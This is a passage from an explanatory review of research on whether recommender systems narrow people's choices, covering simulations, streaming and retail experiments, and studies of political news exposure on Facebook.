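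Designers often suggest *exploration*, which means sometimes showing items other than the apparent favourites. In this simulation, a small amount of random noise in the well-informed system's rankings sped up the drift, because it helped the system find items that hooked the user faster. Larger amounts slowed the drift. Even purely random recommendations caused some drift, because the stock was fixed and the same items kept coming back.

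Adding new items helped more, because a growing catalogue lets the service limit how often it shows any one item. When the catalogue grew in proportion to time, the drift stopped under random choice and under both learning systems. It continued under the two systems with perfect knowledge, which kept picking whatever the user was most interested in or most easily hooked by instead of using the larger catalogue.

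An "item" in this model can also be a whole category. If a user's growing interest is in football, the new football clips that a video service adds every hour all count as the same item. Drift is the distance between a user's present and original interests, so it would be extreme even for someone who came to love all 100 items. The evidence of narrowing therefore comes from the lists, where five items crowded out the other 95, rather than from drift alone.

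### How the range of opinions on offer changes the result

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, applied the same idea to opinions. Each of 500 users has an opinion between −1 and 1 on a single subject, such as whether COVID-19 vaccines are safe. A TikTok-like feed shows them one video at a time, and each video takes one of several evenly spaced positions on the same scale. A user with opinion $x$ watches a fraction $w=1/(1+e^{-5xc})$ of a video with position $c$, so people watch more of what they agree with, especially if they and the video are both extreme. The opinion then becomes

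$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,\bigl[\,w\,c+(1-w)\,x_t\bigr]+0.1\,x_0$$

where $x_0$ is the opinion the user began with. The system scores each position by how often the user has liked such videos, how long the user watched them, and how many likes they have recently had from everybody. It usually recommends the positions with high scores, but sometimes tries others.

The outcome depended on how many positions the videos could take. When only the two extremes were available, users liked and watched over 90% of the videos they were recommended, and the population split into two camps that appeared hostile to each other. When a neutral position was added, neutral videos went viral because more users were near the middle than near either extreme, and opinions moved toward the middle. With three to nine positions, opinions generally drew closer together, most of all when one position was exactly neutral. With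 eleven or more, nearly all users could find videos close to their existing opinions, and opinions hardly moved.

This explains why two earlier models disagreed. As Davidson and Ye point out, Rossi and colleagues modeled one user who was offered a choice of two extreme articles, and found that opinions became more extreme. Lanzetti and colleagues allowed articles from across the whole range of opinion, and found that the population's opinions stayed the same.

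With eleven positions, opinions moved apart when the system gave more weight to a user's own history than to overall popularity, and together when it did the reverse. Davidson and Ye present viral content as a remedy for polarisation, but it can also narrow what people see. In one of their runs, the system ended up recommending a single near-neutral position to every user from then on, and opinions converged because everyone was watching the same thing.

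The effect also depended on the population's initial opinions. With 21 positions and a system that seldom strayed from its best guesses, the average squared opinion in a mostly neutral population rose by 69%, a considerable shift toward the extremes, but an already divided population became slightly less divided. A researcher who studied only a divided population might therefore conclude that such a system is harmless.

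These results depend on simulated users who are very easy to persuade. By the formula above, somebody with a mildly favourable opinion of 0.2 who sees one strongly favourable video watches 73% of it and ends up with an opinion of 0.73. Davidson and Ye repeated their simulations with much weaker influence, under which the same video would move the person to 0.32, and found smaller effects with a similar pattern. Even a move from 0.2 to 0.32 is large for one video, because the measured effects on real people that Stray and colleagues reviewed tend to be small. The pattern may hold with realistic numbers, but the size of the simulated effects means very little.

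### Shoppers played by a language model

Simple formulas for human behaviour are easy to criticise, and some researchers now use language models to simulate users instead. Yang and colleagues did this to compare generative recommenders, which produce an item's code piece by piece, with conventional ones, which score whole items. Their simulation of toy shoppers showed how the level of category detail can reverse a result.

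Each simulated shopper started with a real Amazon customer's purchase history, which a language model used to write a profile of the customer's interests and motives. The simulation had 4,905 shoppers for office products and 19,412 for toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender offered every shopper five products, the language model picked one for each shopper, and the recommender retrained on all the choices. Every five rounds, the language model rewrote each profile based on the shopper's purchases, so tastes could change.

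The table shows the average overlap (Jaccard similarity) between two shoppers' lists in the last round and the Gini coefficient for toys, a measure of concentration.

| Recommender | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini coefficient for toys, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598, 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569, 0.760 |
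| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933, 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903, 0.916 |

In most comparisons, the range of categories each shopper saw also shrank, at first fastest under the conventional systems. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The figures for office products support this, but those for toys are more mixed. For toys, OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four systems, and both generative systems ended with more concentrated recommendations than either conventional one. Their recommendations were already more concentrated at the start, so the feedback loop added less, but this difference would matter little to toy makers whose products were rarely recommended.

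The product codes show where the generative systems lost variety. Each product has a sequence of three codes, running roughly from broad to narrow, which the system learns itself and which need not match a shop's categories. For office products, the entropy of TIGER's first code fell by 54% over the 15 rounds, the second by 40% and the third by only 13%. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations at the start and 87% by the end. TIGER's recommendations became concentrated in a few broad groups but still included a fair variety of products within them. This is almost the reverse of a deep filter bubble, in which the broad categories survive and the narrowing happens inside them. OneRec lost much less variety, with entropy falling by between 13% and 19% at each level.

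The source of the product codes and the size of the model both affected how much variety was lost. TIGER lost more variety at the finest level when its codes for office products came from shoppers' behaviour instead of product descriptions, probably because products that sell together, or sell well, then get similar codes. This doesn't always happen, since OneRec lost slightly less variety at the finer levels with behaviour-based codes for toys. Larger versions of OneRec kept more variety, at least for toys. At the end, the largest still used 233 of the 256 possible third codes, while the smallest used only 70.

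Yang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not check the simulated shoppers against the later behaviour of real ones. They advise reading the results as a comparison between recommenders rather than as an estimate of how much real people's choices narrow. Even the comparison depends on the simulated shoppers' quirks affecting all four recommenders alike.

### How far simulated users can stand for people

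Readers can see what a researcher assumed when a simulation uses a formula to model users' choices, but a language model picks items by a rule nobody wrote down. *SimUSER* (2025), which describes a simulator of this kind, acknowledges that its simulated users behave plausibly for unknown reasons. It also says that the simulation does not fully reproduce how page layout and design influence real choices, and that people with short histories provide little information for building a profile.

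*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found a fault in simulated users that could distort studies of narrowing. Its experiment made low-activity users highly active while leaving their tastes and the items on each page unchanged. The active versions went further down the list, as expected, but they also accepted more items that did not match their tastes. A simulation could therefore show highly active users with broad interests merely because the language model makes active users accept more items. The same fault may have affected the highly active explorers in the test by Feng and colleagues.

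*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found few direct comparisons between simulated users and people in interactive settings. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites work by Yoon and colleagues in which simulated users differed systematically from people in their behaviour. In simulations of repeated recommendation, systematic errors are worse than random ones because the feedback loop can amplify them. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reports that simulated users match human preferences more closely when they have a realistic daily life as context, and it compares its simulations with real experiments on food recommendations.

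Comparing a simulator's predictions with real choices is the right kind of test, but a simulator could predict this week's lunch orders very well and still be wrong about how tastes change over a year. To show whether recommendations narrow choices, it must also model boredom, curiosity and habit accurately. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, a shopper who happens to buy three jigsaws may acquire a profile that describes a jigsaw lover, and then shop accordingly. Some of the narrowing could therefore come from the language model relying too heavily on the profiles it wrote. The shoppers also had to choose one of the five products every time, while a real customer tired of jigsaws could search for something else or close the page.

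### Assumptions that decide whether a model narrows

The table sets out the assumptions behind the main models.

| Model | What users know | Can tastes change? | What the system goes by | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Nearly all of an item's value to them | No | Mostly past choices, relearned every round | Overlap between users, compared with ideal recommendations |
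| Aridor and colleagues | What they have learned from similar items | No, only beliefs about items | The true common value of each item and the user's beliefs | Variety for each user, and overlap between users |
| Anwar and colleagues | Rough impressions of quality and genre | No | Past consumption, or facts about the items | Variety for each user, and differences between users |
| Jiang and colleagues | Their present interest in each item | Yes | Clicks, or perfect knowledge of the user | How far interests move from where they began |
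| Davidson and Ye | Their opinion and the video's position | Yes, very quickly | Likes, viewing time and popularity | How spread out and how extreme opinions are |
| Yang and colleagues | A written profile and recent purchases | Yes, when the profile changes | Predictions of the next purchase | Variety for each user, overlap and concentration |

The different measures in the last column account for some of the disagreement. *T-RECS* surveyed 14 simulation studies and found that each used its own measures. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) adds that researchers often report their methods too vaguely for others to repeat or generalise the results. But the models would still produce conflicting results if every study used the same measures.

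In models with fixed tastes, a recommender with good information widens the choices of people who would otherwise stay close to what they know, and narrows the choices of people who would otherwise stray from their tastes by mistake. A system that learns from past choices makes people more alike in both kinds of model, because it promotes items that are already popular. Retraining it on choices it has influenced adds to this effect. Correcting the data for that influence could weaken the effect even if users' behavior stayed the same.

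When tastes can change, more depends on whether repetition strengthens or weakens an interest. If it strengthens the interest, accurate recommendations speed up the narrowing, and only a steady supply of new kinds of item holds it back, provided the service shows them. If it weakens the interest, people will leave the narrow part of the catalogue by themselves, as long as they can find a way out. The supply of items also determines where people can end up, as the neutral videos did in the opinion model. In nearly all these simulations, people have to pick something every round, and friends, newspapers and rival services are missing or appear only as a few random items, so the system has more power over people than it would in real life.

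Pappalardo and colleagues observe that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and are poor at revealing effects that nobody expected. Researchers can test some of these assumptions on people, for instance by tracking a person's reactions to repeated recommendations of the same kind of item. The results may well differ by subject, since a person can tire of a song in a week but support the same political party for forty years. A single value of $k$ is therefore unlikely to fit both music and politics.

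## Evidence from films, music and shopping

Studies of real customers need fewer assumptions than simulations, but fair comparisons are harder to find. Some researchers compare people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them. Others use experiments in which a company randomly decides what each customer gets. The experiments give much better evidence about cause, but those described here lasted between one week and two months, which is a short time for a feedback loop to develop.

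### People who take recommendations and people who don't

In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui and colleagues followed MovieLens users. They left out each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had suggested those films to learn about new users, and ratings from the next three months, when people might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and measured how similar the films were, using tags that describe their content. They then compared "takers", who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, with "ignorers", who never took any.

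MovieLens recommended a slightly narrower range of films over time, and the films users rated also became more alike. But users who took the recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them, and they rated films more highly. In a post about the study, Nguyen (2014) concluded that narrowing is natural as people develop preferences, and that recommenders can help them keep a wider range than they otherwise would.

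The claim about recommenders goes further than the evidence, because users chose for themselves whether to take recommendations. Somebody in the mood to explore will probably take more recommendations and also watch a wider range of films, even if the recommendations have no effect. Somebody working through every Hitchcock film doesn't need recommendations, and their viewing will narrow anyway. Comparing each group with its own past accounts for any long-standing difference in how broad their tastes were, but not for the possibility that their tastes were already changing in different directions. The users who ignored recommendations were also on a site that offered them, so their viewing isn't evidence of what people would watch on a site without any.

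Aridor and colleagues offer their ring simulation, in which recommendations draw people away from what they already know, as an explanation of the MovieLens result. The simulation can reproduce the pattern, which makes a causal effect plausible, but the pattern could also have arisen in another way.

The recommendations themselves also narrowed on Bilibili, the Chinese video platform. Zhao and colleagues gave their two simulated users new accounts, and after 800 interactions the variety of recommended content had fallen by 20% for one and 40% for the other. Some of that fall is expected as a service adapts to a new user.

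### Music that people choose and music chosen for them

Most Spotify listeners sometimes pick songs themselves and sometimes let the service pick, so researchers can compare the two kinds of listening within the same person. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used records of more than 100 million users who played songs about 70 billion times in 28 days of July 2019. It focused on paying subscribers, because the free version restricts what people can play. The paper classed listening as *organic* if it came from a search, the person's own collection or another user's playlist, and as *programmed* if it came from a personalised playlist, a playlist by Spotify's editors or an automatic radio station.

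To measure variety, they used a map of songs that Spotify had built from over 850 million playlists. Songs that often appear on the same playlists lie close together on it. Each song $j$ has a list of 40 numbers, $\mathbf s_j$, and a listener who plays it $w_j$ times gets the score

$$\mathrm{GS}=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\,\frac{\mathbf s_j\cdot\boldsymbol\mu}{\lVert\mathbf s_j\rVert\,\lVert\boldsymbol\mu\rVert}$$

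where $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average of all the songs the listener played. A score near 1 means that the songs are much alike, and a lower score means more variety. Unlike entropy, the score takes account of how alike the songs are.

Nearly all listeners' programmed listening was less varied than their organic listening. The gap was smaller for older people. Listeners over 45 had less varied organic listening and more varied programmed listening than those aged 18 to 24. Anderson and colleagues also compared how varied people's listening was in July 2018 and July 2019. People whose listening had become more varied got relatively more of their music from their own collections and playlists, and less from programmed sources, than those whose listening had become less varied.

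Anderson and colleagues call these results associations, which do not show that Spotify's recommendations narrow anyone's listening. A radio station may be narrow because people put it on when they want more of the same, such as while working, and use the search box when they feel curious.

The score also depends on how many songs it covers. If all the songs were completely unrelated, a listener who played two of them equally often would score 0.71, and one who played 100 equally often would score 0.1. If a person hears fewer programmed songs than organic ones, the programmed listening therefore tends to look narrower for that reason alone. Comparing equal numbers of songs would avoid this problem.

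The study included a randomised experiment on who benefits from personalised ranking, though it did not test whether ranking narrows listening. For a week, Spotify varied the order of songs in seven playlists, one for each decade since the 1950s, for 540,000 users of the free version. Ranking songs by similarity to the listener's past choices instead of by popularity led listeners with focused tastes to play 26% more songs and those with varied tastes to play 10% more. Focused listeners are easier to predict, so a service that wants more plays has a stronger reason to personalise for people whose range is already narrow.

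Grouping editors' playlists with personalised ones may also hide a difference between them. *Follow the guides* (2021) reports that, depending on which of four types a listener belongs to, one kind of recommendation can increase variety while the other reduces it. It also found that French radio stations repeated songs more than streaming listeners did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. Someone who switches from radio to streaming might therefore hear less repetition but more songs by popular artists.

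### A shop with and without recommendations

For two weeks in August 2013, the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers showed recommendations to some visitors and none to others, a comparison that is rare outside simulations. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017; journal version 2019) analysed data on 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. When visitors looked at a product, 137,167 of them saw a panel of items that its buyers had also bought, 124,770 saw a panel of items that its viewers had also viewed, and 876,301 saw no panel.

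Both panels used *item-based* collaborative filtering, which looks for products that have similar customers instead of matching customers by their purchases. The system also used what each visitor had already viewed or bought.

Both panels made sales more concentrated, and the purchase-based panel had the larger effect. Lee and Hosanagar measured this over narrow product categories, such as speakers or desktop computers. The table compares visitors who saw the purchase-based panel with those who saw none.

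| | No recommendations | Purchase-based recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales in the top category | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Share of sales in the top five categories | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Other categories that share at least one customer with a top-five category, on average | 36.2 | 51.8 |

The last row shows that customers combined more kinds of product. Sales did not spread out across products, however, because the system sent similar customers to similar products. This was clear among films, where each person's purchases became more varied while total purchases became more concentrated. The best-selling genre was action without recommendations and comedy with the purchase-based panel, and comedy's market share was 11 percentage points higher than action's had been.

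Lee and Hosanagar found no clear change in the variety of each person's purchases across the whole shop. This is weak evidence that there was no change, because only 1.5% of visitors bought anything and most of those bought one item, which is too few to measure variety.

Customers with the purchase-based panel bought 2.56 items each on average, compared with 2.44 without recommendations. Sales of little-known products rose, but sales of popular products rose by more, so sales became more concentrated overall. A small manufacturer could therefore sell more than before and still lose market share.

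The experiment measured the immediate effect of recommendations better than it measured any feedback loop. The retailer updated the system every three days, but it used data from the whole site, where more than three quarters of visitors saw no recommendation panel. If every visitor had seen recommendations, the system would have learned from far more behaviour that it had influenced.

### Personal podcasts or popular ones

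A Spotify experiment in spring 2019 produced almost the reverse of the retailer's result. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed data on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, the home screen of Spotify's mobile app included a row of ten podcasts. For 405,401 people, a neural network chose the podcasts from their music history and demographic details, so people with similar musical tastes would tend to get similar suggestions. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country.

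Holtz and colleagues found that personalised recommendations increased the number of people who played a podcast by 36% and the number of plays per person by 29%. Among those who listened, the average entropy over 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower with personalisation. The distance between each listener's mix of categories and the average mix rose by 6%. Personalisation was therefore associated with less variety in what each person played, on average, and larger differences between listeners.

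The between-user figure is the more reliable of the two. Personalised recommendations attracted many people who would not otherwise have listened, so the listeners in the two groups differed somewhat. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either list, and found a similar drop in entropy of 11.3%. That estimate needs further assumptions, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done with each list.

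Across all subscribers in the experiment, the result reversed, with average entropy 21% higher under personalised recommendations. People who play no podcasts score 0, as do people who play only comedy, so getting more people to listen raises the average even if each listener's range is narrower.

A podcast can belong to several categories, and Spotify's researchers split each play evenly among them, so the number of labels on a show also affects entropy. One play of a parenting show with four labels gives an entropy of 2 bits, while ten plays of different shows labelled only as true crime give 0. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in entropy came from personalised recommendations leading people to shows with fewer labels.

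The narrowing was strongest on the home screen, where the recommendations appeared. Entropy was 17.7% lower for podcasts people started there and 3.3% lower for those they found elsewhere in the app. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared. This is reassuring about short exposure, but it is little evidence about the effects of years of exposure. Spotify fixed the lists in advance and hid the row once a person had played or followed any podcast, so there was no repeated cycle of recommendation and response.

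Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the retailer's because the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity were different. The baseline probably also matters a great deal. A top-ten list steers everyone in a demographic group towards the same shows, so replacing it with personalised recommendations will almost inevitably make people differ more. Shoppers without recommendations already browse on their own, and a system that learns from past purchases can make what they buy more alike.

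The type of product may also affect the result. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated the same kinds of recommender with data from Amazon and the music site Last.fm. As simulated users adopted more of the recommendations, the music each user listened to became much more varied. The effect on Amazon purchases was mild, and some recommenders made them slightly less varied when users adopted an intermediate share of the recommendations.

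### A newer recommender against an older one

Aridor and colleagues used an experiment at Netflix to study the effects of improving recommendations that were already personalised. From February to April 2025, they compared two groups among 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. These were routine changes, such as adjusting the weights given to plays and thumbs-up ratings when training the system, and none aimed to promote titles of a particular popularity.

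| Outcome | Change with the newer recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (Herfindahl-Hirschman index) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (same index) | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per subscriber | +1.2% |
| Total plays per subscriber | +0.62% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The index here covers individual titles, so it equals the chance that two randomly chosen plays are of the same title. That chance fell by a relative 1.2%. Recommendations changed nearly five times as much as viewing did, presumably because subscribers could still search for the hits, continue a series, or ignore the new suggestions.

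These effects are small, but they come from only two months of routine work on a system Netflix has been improving for two decades. Multiplying them by six would not give a reliable yearly figure, because later improvements may help different titles or bring smaller gains.

The experiment gives good evidence that viewing became less concentrated across the population. It gives weaker evidence about the breadth of each person's viewing, because a subscriber can play more titles without watching more kinds of titles. For example, two extra thrillers count the same as a thriller and an opera.

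Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment cannot show whether Netflix's recommendations as a whole narrow viewing. All of the researchers worked for Netflix during the project, so they were assessing their employer's product. Only a company with access to such a system could have run this test, so independent researchers would find it hard to repeat.

### Why hits get too much space

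Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift to reduced *popularity bias*, a system's tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. A recommender needs data to predict who will enjoy a title, and hits produce far more data than other titles. When the evidence about a lesser-known title is weak, the system recommends a hit instead.

Their model divides titles into hits, moderately popular titles and obscure ones. If $p$ is the share of people whose best match is in a group, and $q$ is the chance that the system recognises this, the share of recommendations that go to hits is

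$$f_{\text{hit}}=p_{\text{hit}}+p_{\text{mid}}(1-q_{\text{mid}})+p_{\text{obscure}}(1-q_{\text{obscure}})$$

In an invented example, a hit suits 50% of people best, a moderately popular title 40% and an obscure one 10%. The system recognises half of the 40% and a tenth of the 10%, and recommends the hit to everyone else. The hit therefore gets 79% of recommendations, although it is the best choice for only 50% of people. If an update raises the two recognition rates to 60% and 12%, the hit's share falls to about 75%, while the moderately popular title's share rises from 20% to 24% and the obscure one's from 1% to 1.2%.

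In practice, as in the model, recommendations and plays moved away from the top 5% of titles, mostly towards the next 45%, while the bottom half hardly gained. Obscure titles still produced too little data, and few people would have liked them best anyway. This match only modestly supports the explanation, because the model is built on the assumption that better technology helps the middle group most.

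The rise in viewing is more informative because it suggests that Netflix's older system recommended hits too often. If it had recommended them only as often as people wanted, replacing some of them with other titles should have reduced viewing or led more people to search. Instead, people watched slightly more, and the share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations rose by 0.5%. However, the updates changed many parts of the system at once, so the experiment cannot show that reducing popularity bias caused these increases.

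The retailer's results show greater concentration but do not establish bias as clearly, since the customers who bought the comedies may have wanted them. Fleder and Hosanagar warned that such a bias can prevent better matches between products and customers. The Netflix experiment provides some evidence that matching improves as the bias weakens. Subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter. The average title they started was no better liked than before, perhaps because the additional titles included some that only mildly interested them.

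### What older methods might do today

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how Netflix viewing would change under three simpler recommender systems, since giving subscribers random recommendations for months would be costly for a streaming service. In the model, the chance that someone plays a title on a given day depends on how well it fits their viewing history. The chance is higher if the title appears on their home page, by an amount that depends on the title and its place on the page. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million US subscribers, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles.

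They then replaced the recommendations in the model and calculated what people would watch. Each figure in the table is a change from Netflix's current system.

| Alternative recommender | Chance of watching anything that day | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
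| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

By these estimates, matrix factorisation, a classic form of collaborative filtering, would concentrate viewing almost as much as showing everyone the same list of hits. This fits the retailer's experience with another older form of collaborative filtering, and suggests that findings about one generation of recommenders may not apply to the next.

Random recommendations would make viewing only slightly less concentrated than it is now, probably because people who get useless suggestions fall back on what they already want to watch, which is often a hit.

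The two measures of concentration again give different impressions. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index depends heavily on the biggest titles, so it rises sharply when a few of them gain viewers. The Gini coefficient reflects inequality among all 7,000 titles, most of which would have small audiences under any of these systems.

Zielnicki and colleagues also used the model to study why people watch what Netflix recommends. They compared people who received a recommendation for a title with average people who did not. About 51% of the difference in their chances of watching arose because Netflix had picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% arose because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation than average, and only 7% came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. Counting how often people watched recommended titles would therefore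 greatly overstate the system's influence.

All these figures are model estimates, not results of giving people different recommenders. To separate the effect of a recommendation from a person's existing tastes, Zielnicki and colleagues used ordinary variation in what Netflix showed to people with similar histories. They treated this variation as random after accounting for the data available to the recommender.

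The researchers tested the model with a randomised experiment. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million subscribers each saw more of some kinds of title and fewer of others, such as more films and fewer series. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they watched. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes to the home page. It is less convincing evidence that the model can predict the effects of replacing the recommender entirely, which would change the page far more than the experiment did.

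The matrix factorisation in the comparison was also a basic version that the researchers had not tuned. It represents the technology Netflix used ten years earlier but does not reproduce any system the company ran, so the 37.5% rise in concentration may reflect poor tuning as well as the method. The researchers were all Netflix employees except for one paid contractor, and the results again favoured the company's product.

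The model also assumes that people would trust a worse recommender as much as they trust the current one. Zielnicki and colleagues think this makes their estimates of lost viewing too low, since people would soon learn to ignore bad suggestions. The effect on variety is harder to guess, because subscribers who gave up on the home page might search for a show that everyone at work was discussing, or for an old favourite that hardly anyone else watches.

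## Evidence from news and political content

Before anyone reads a news story on Facebook, a friend or a page has to share it, the ranking software has to show it, and the person has to click on it. Each step can remove stories from the opposing political side. The term "filter bubble" usually refers only to what the software removes, so researchers have tried to measure the steps separately.

### What each method can show

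| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing records | The pages that a panel of people visit, across many sites | Stories a site offered that nobody on the panel clicked |
| Platform data | What friends shared, what appeared on screen and what people clicked | Whatever people read elsewhere |
| Automated test accounts | What a site recommends to an account with a known history | How real people choose and react |
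| Donated data | What a site showed real people who agreed to share their records | People who would never agree to this |
| Randomised experiments | What changes when the system changes | Slow effects, and any system the company won't try |

Platform data come closest to covering every step, but outsiders usually need the company's help to get them. Even with these data, researchers need an experiment, or test accounts set up for the comparison, to learn what people would have seen under a different system.

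### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) is the best-known attempt to separate the steps. Pariser answered it by restating what his book had been about. The researchers, who all worked for Facebook, used data on 10.1 million American users who gave their political leaning in their profiles. They scored 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by the politics of the people who shared them. HuffPost averaged −0.65 and Fox News 0.80. A story was *cross-cutting* if the people who shared it were mainly on the opposite political side from the user.

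| Share of hard news that was cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Among stories that friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| Among stories that appeared in the feed | about 22.5% | about 34% |
| Among stories that people clicked | about 21.5% | about 30% |

The last two rows come from applying the study's ratios to the shares above them. Ranking made liberals 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than an agreeable one, and conservatives 5% less likely. Among the stories they saw, liberals were 6% less likely to click a cross-cutting one than an agreeable one, and conservatives 17% less likely.

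Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited cross-cutting news more than ranking did. That holds for conservatives, but for liberals ranking removed slightly more than clicking did. Friends mattered far more than either for liberals, accounting for 21 of the 23.5 percentage points by which their share of cross-cutting news fell. About 20% of a typical liberal's politically identified friends were conservative, and 18% of a typical conservative's were liberal, but liberals had fewer friends who shared news from the other side.

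The comparison between ranking and choice drew fierce criticism. In the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), the media researcher Christian Sandvig likened it to asking whether smoking or coal mining is worse for coal miners who smoke. People can click only on what the ranking shows them, so the effects add up and neither is an excuse for the other. The ranking also depends on earlier clicks, which makes it hard to tell whether a story is missing because of the ranking or the user's choices.

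A link at the top of the feed was about 10–15% more likely to get a click than the same link in fortieth place. Bakshy and colleagues adjusted their click figures for position, which makes sense if the aim is to isolate choice. But their ranking figures measure only whether a story appeared on screen. If the software pushed a cross-cutting story down to fortieth place and the user scrolled past it, neither set of figures includes that loss. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thought the effect of position was the study's most important finding.

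Sandvig also objected that the study covered only 4% of Facebook users, since few people state a recognisable political leaning in their profiles. In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), Bakshy and colleagues put the figure at 25% of active American adults. The study included 10.1 million people, so Sandvig's percentage implies a total of about 250 million users, and Bakshy's implies about 40 million. Bakshy and colleagues were probably counting only people who logged in often and read hard news. Either way, people who state their politics in their profiles are unlikely to be typical. Within the study, users with a weaker leaning had more cross-cutting news at every step, so the average Facebook user may well have had a more mixed feed than these figures suggest.

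Facebook also influences who people's friends are by suggesting people to befriend. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, conceded that the 2015 conclusion had ignored this. The drop from 45% to 24% therefore does not come entirely from friendships made through school, family and work.

### Whole websites or single articles

Eight years later, a much larger study seemed to show that ranking did divide people. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American adults around the 2020 election. Its measure, *ideological segregation*, is 0 if liberals and conservatives get their news from the same places and 1 if they share none. Segregation was high for news people could have seen, higher for what they did see, and higher again for what they engaged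 with. Lazer told Northeastern Global News (*Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*) that pages and groups contributed substantially more to this segregation than posts by ordinary users.

Messing disputes the increase in segregation after ranking, which appears when researchers treat each website as one source but not when they treat each link separately. Suppose liberals and conservatives both follow links to YouTube, but liberals watch only left-wing videos and conservatives only right-wing ones. Segregation is 0 between websites and 1 between links. If the ranking then shows everybody fewer YouTube links, perhaps because they load slowly, people's remaining news comes from more partisan websites. Segregation between websites rises, although the two sides were already watching completely different videos.

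Messing is a former Facebook employee and a co-author of the 2015 study, so he is hardly neutral. But González-Bailón and colleagues also warn that a focus on websites understates segregation, which makes it hard to defend using websites to measure the effect of ranking. Segregation was much higher when measured by individual links. Ranking slightly increased it for news shared by users and pages and reduced it for news shared in groups, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Facebook users were therefore more divided than the website figures suggest, and ranking contributed less to the division.

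In a more direct comparison from the same research project, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some users to a chronological feed. Messing reports that the ranked feed contained larger shares of posts from both like-minded and cross-cutting sources than the chronological feed did, and a smaller share from moderate or mixed sources. Among political posts alone, the ranked feed had fewer from like-minded sources. It is difficult to call this a filter bubble, but a feed with less from moderate sources and more from partisan sources on both sides is not obviously an improvement.

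Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured articles' slant from their text instead of from who shares them. Experts rated several thousand articles from very left-wing to very right-wing, and a language model trained on most of those ratings scored about a million articles that some 100 American news outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets. A Democrat and a Republican who both read the *New York Times* every day can therefore see articles with quite different slants, for example if one reads Paul Krugman's columns and the other reads Bret Stephens's.

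Braghieri and colleagues used Facebook data to compare the articles that the two political sides clicked. The average gap in slant was 89% of the distance between a typical *New York Times* article and a typical Fox News one. If they had assigned every article its outlet's average slant, the measured gap would have been about a third smaller.

The articles on people's screens accounted for 83% of the gap in clicks, and people's choices among those articles accounted for the other 17%. Braghieri and colleagues also estimated that if feeds reflected only what friends shared, the gap in what people saw would be at least 60% of its actual size. Multiplying the two figures suggests that friends' sharing could produce at least half of the gap in clicks. Everything else that shapes a feed, including the ranking and the pages that people choose to follow, could account for up to a third. This calculation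 is rough, but like the 2015 figures, it suggests that friends matter a great deal, and it gives little support to the idea that clicks matter most.

These shares can change over time because Facebook keeps changing its software. In a paper written for the academic job market, Shaw estimates how strongly sharing by one political group predicts what other groups see, and calculates from this that homophily in news exposure rose by 117% at the time of one algorithm update. *Engagement, Content Quality and Ideology over Time on the Facebook URL Dataset* (2024) finds that the ideological gap in news engagement widened at two points, which it relates to two major changes to the feed. The timing doesn't prove that the updates caused these increases, since news and audiences change as well. Even so, the 5% and 8% figures from 2014 are a very unreliable guide to Facebook today.

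### Search engines and chatbots

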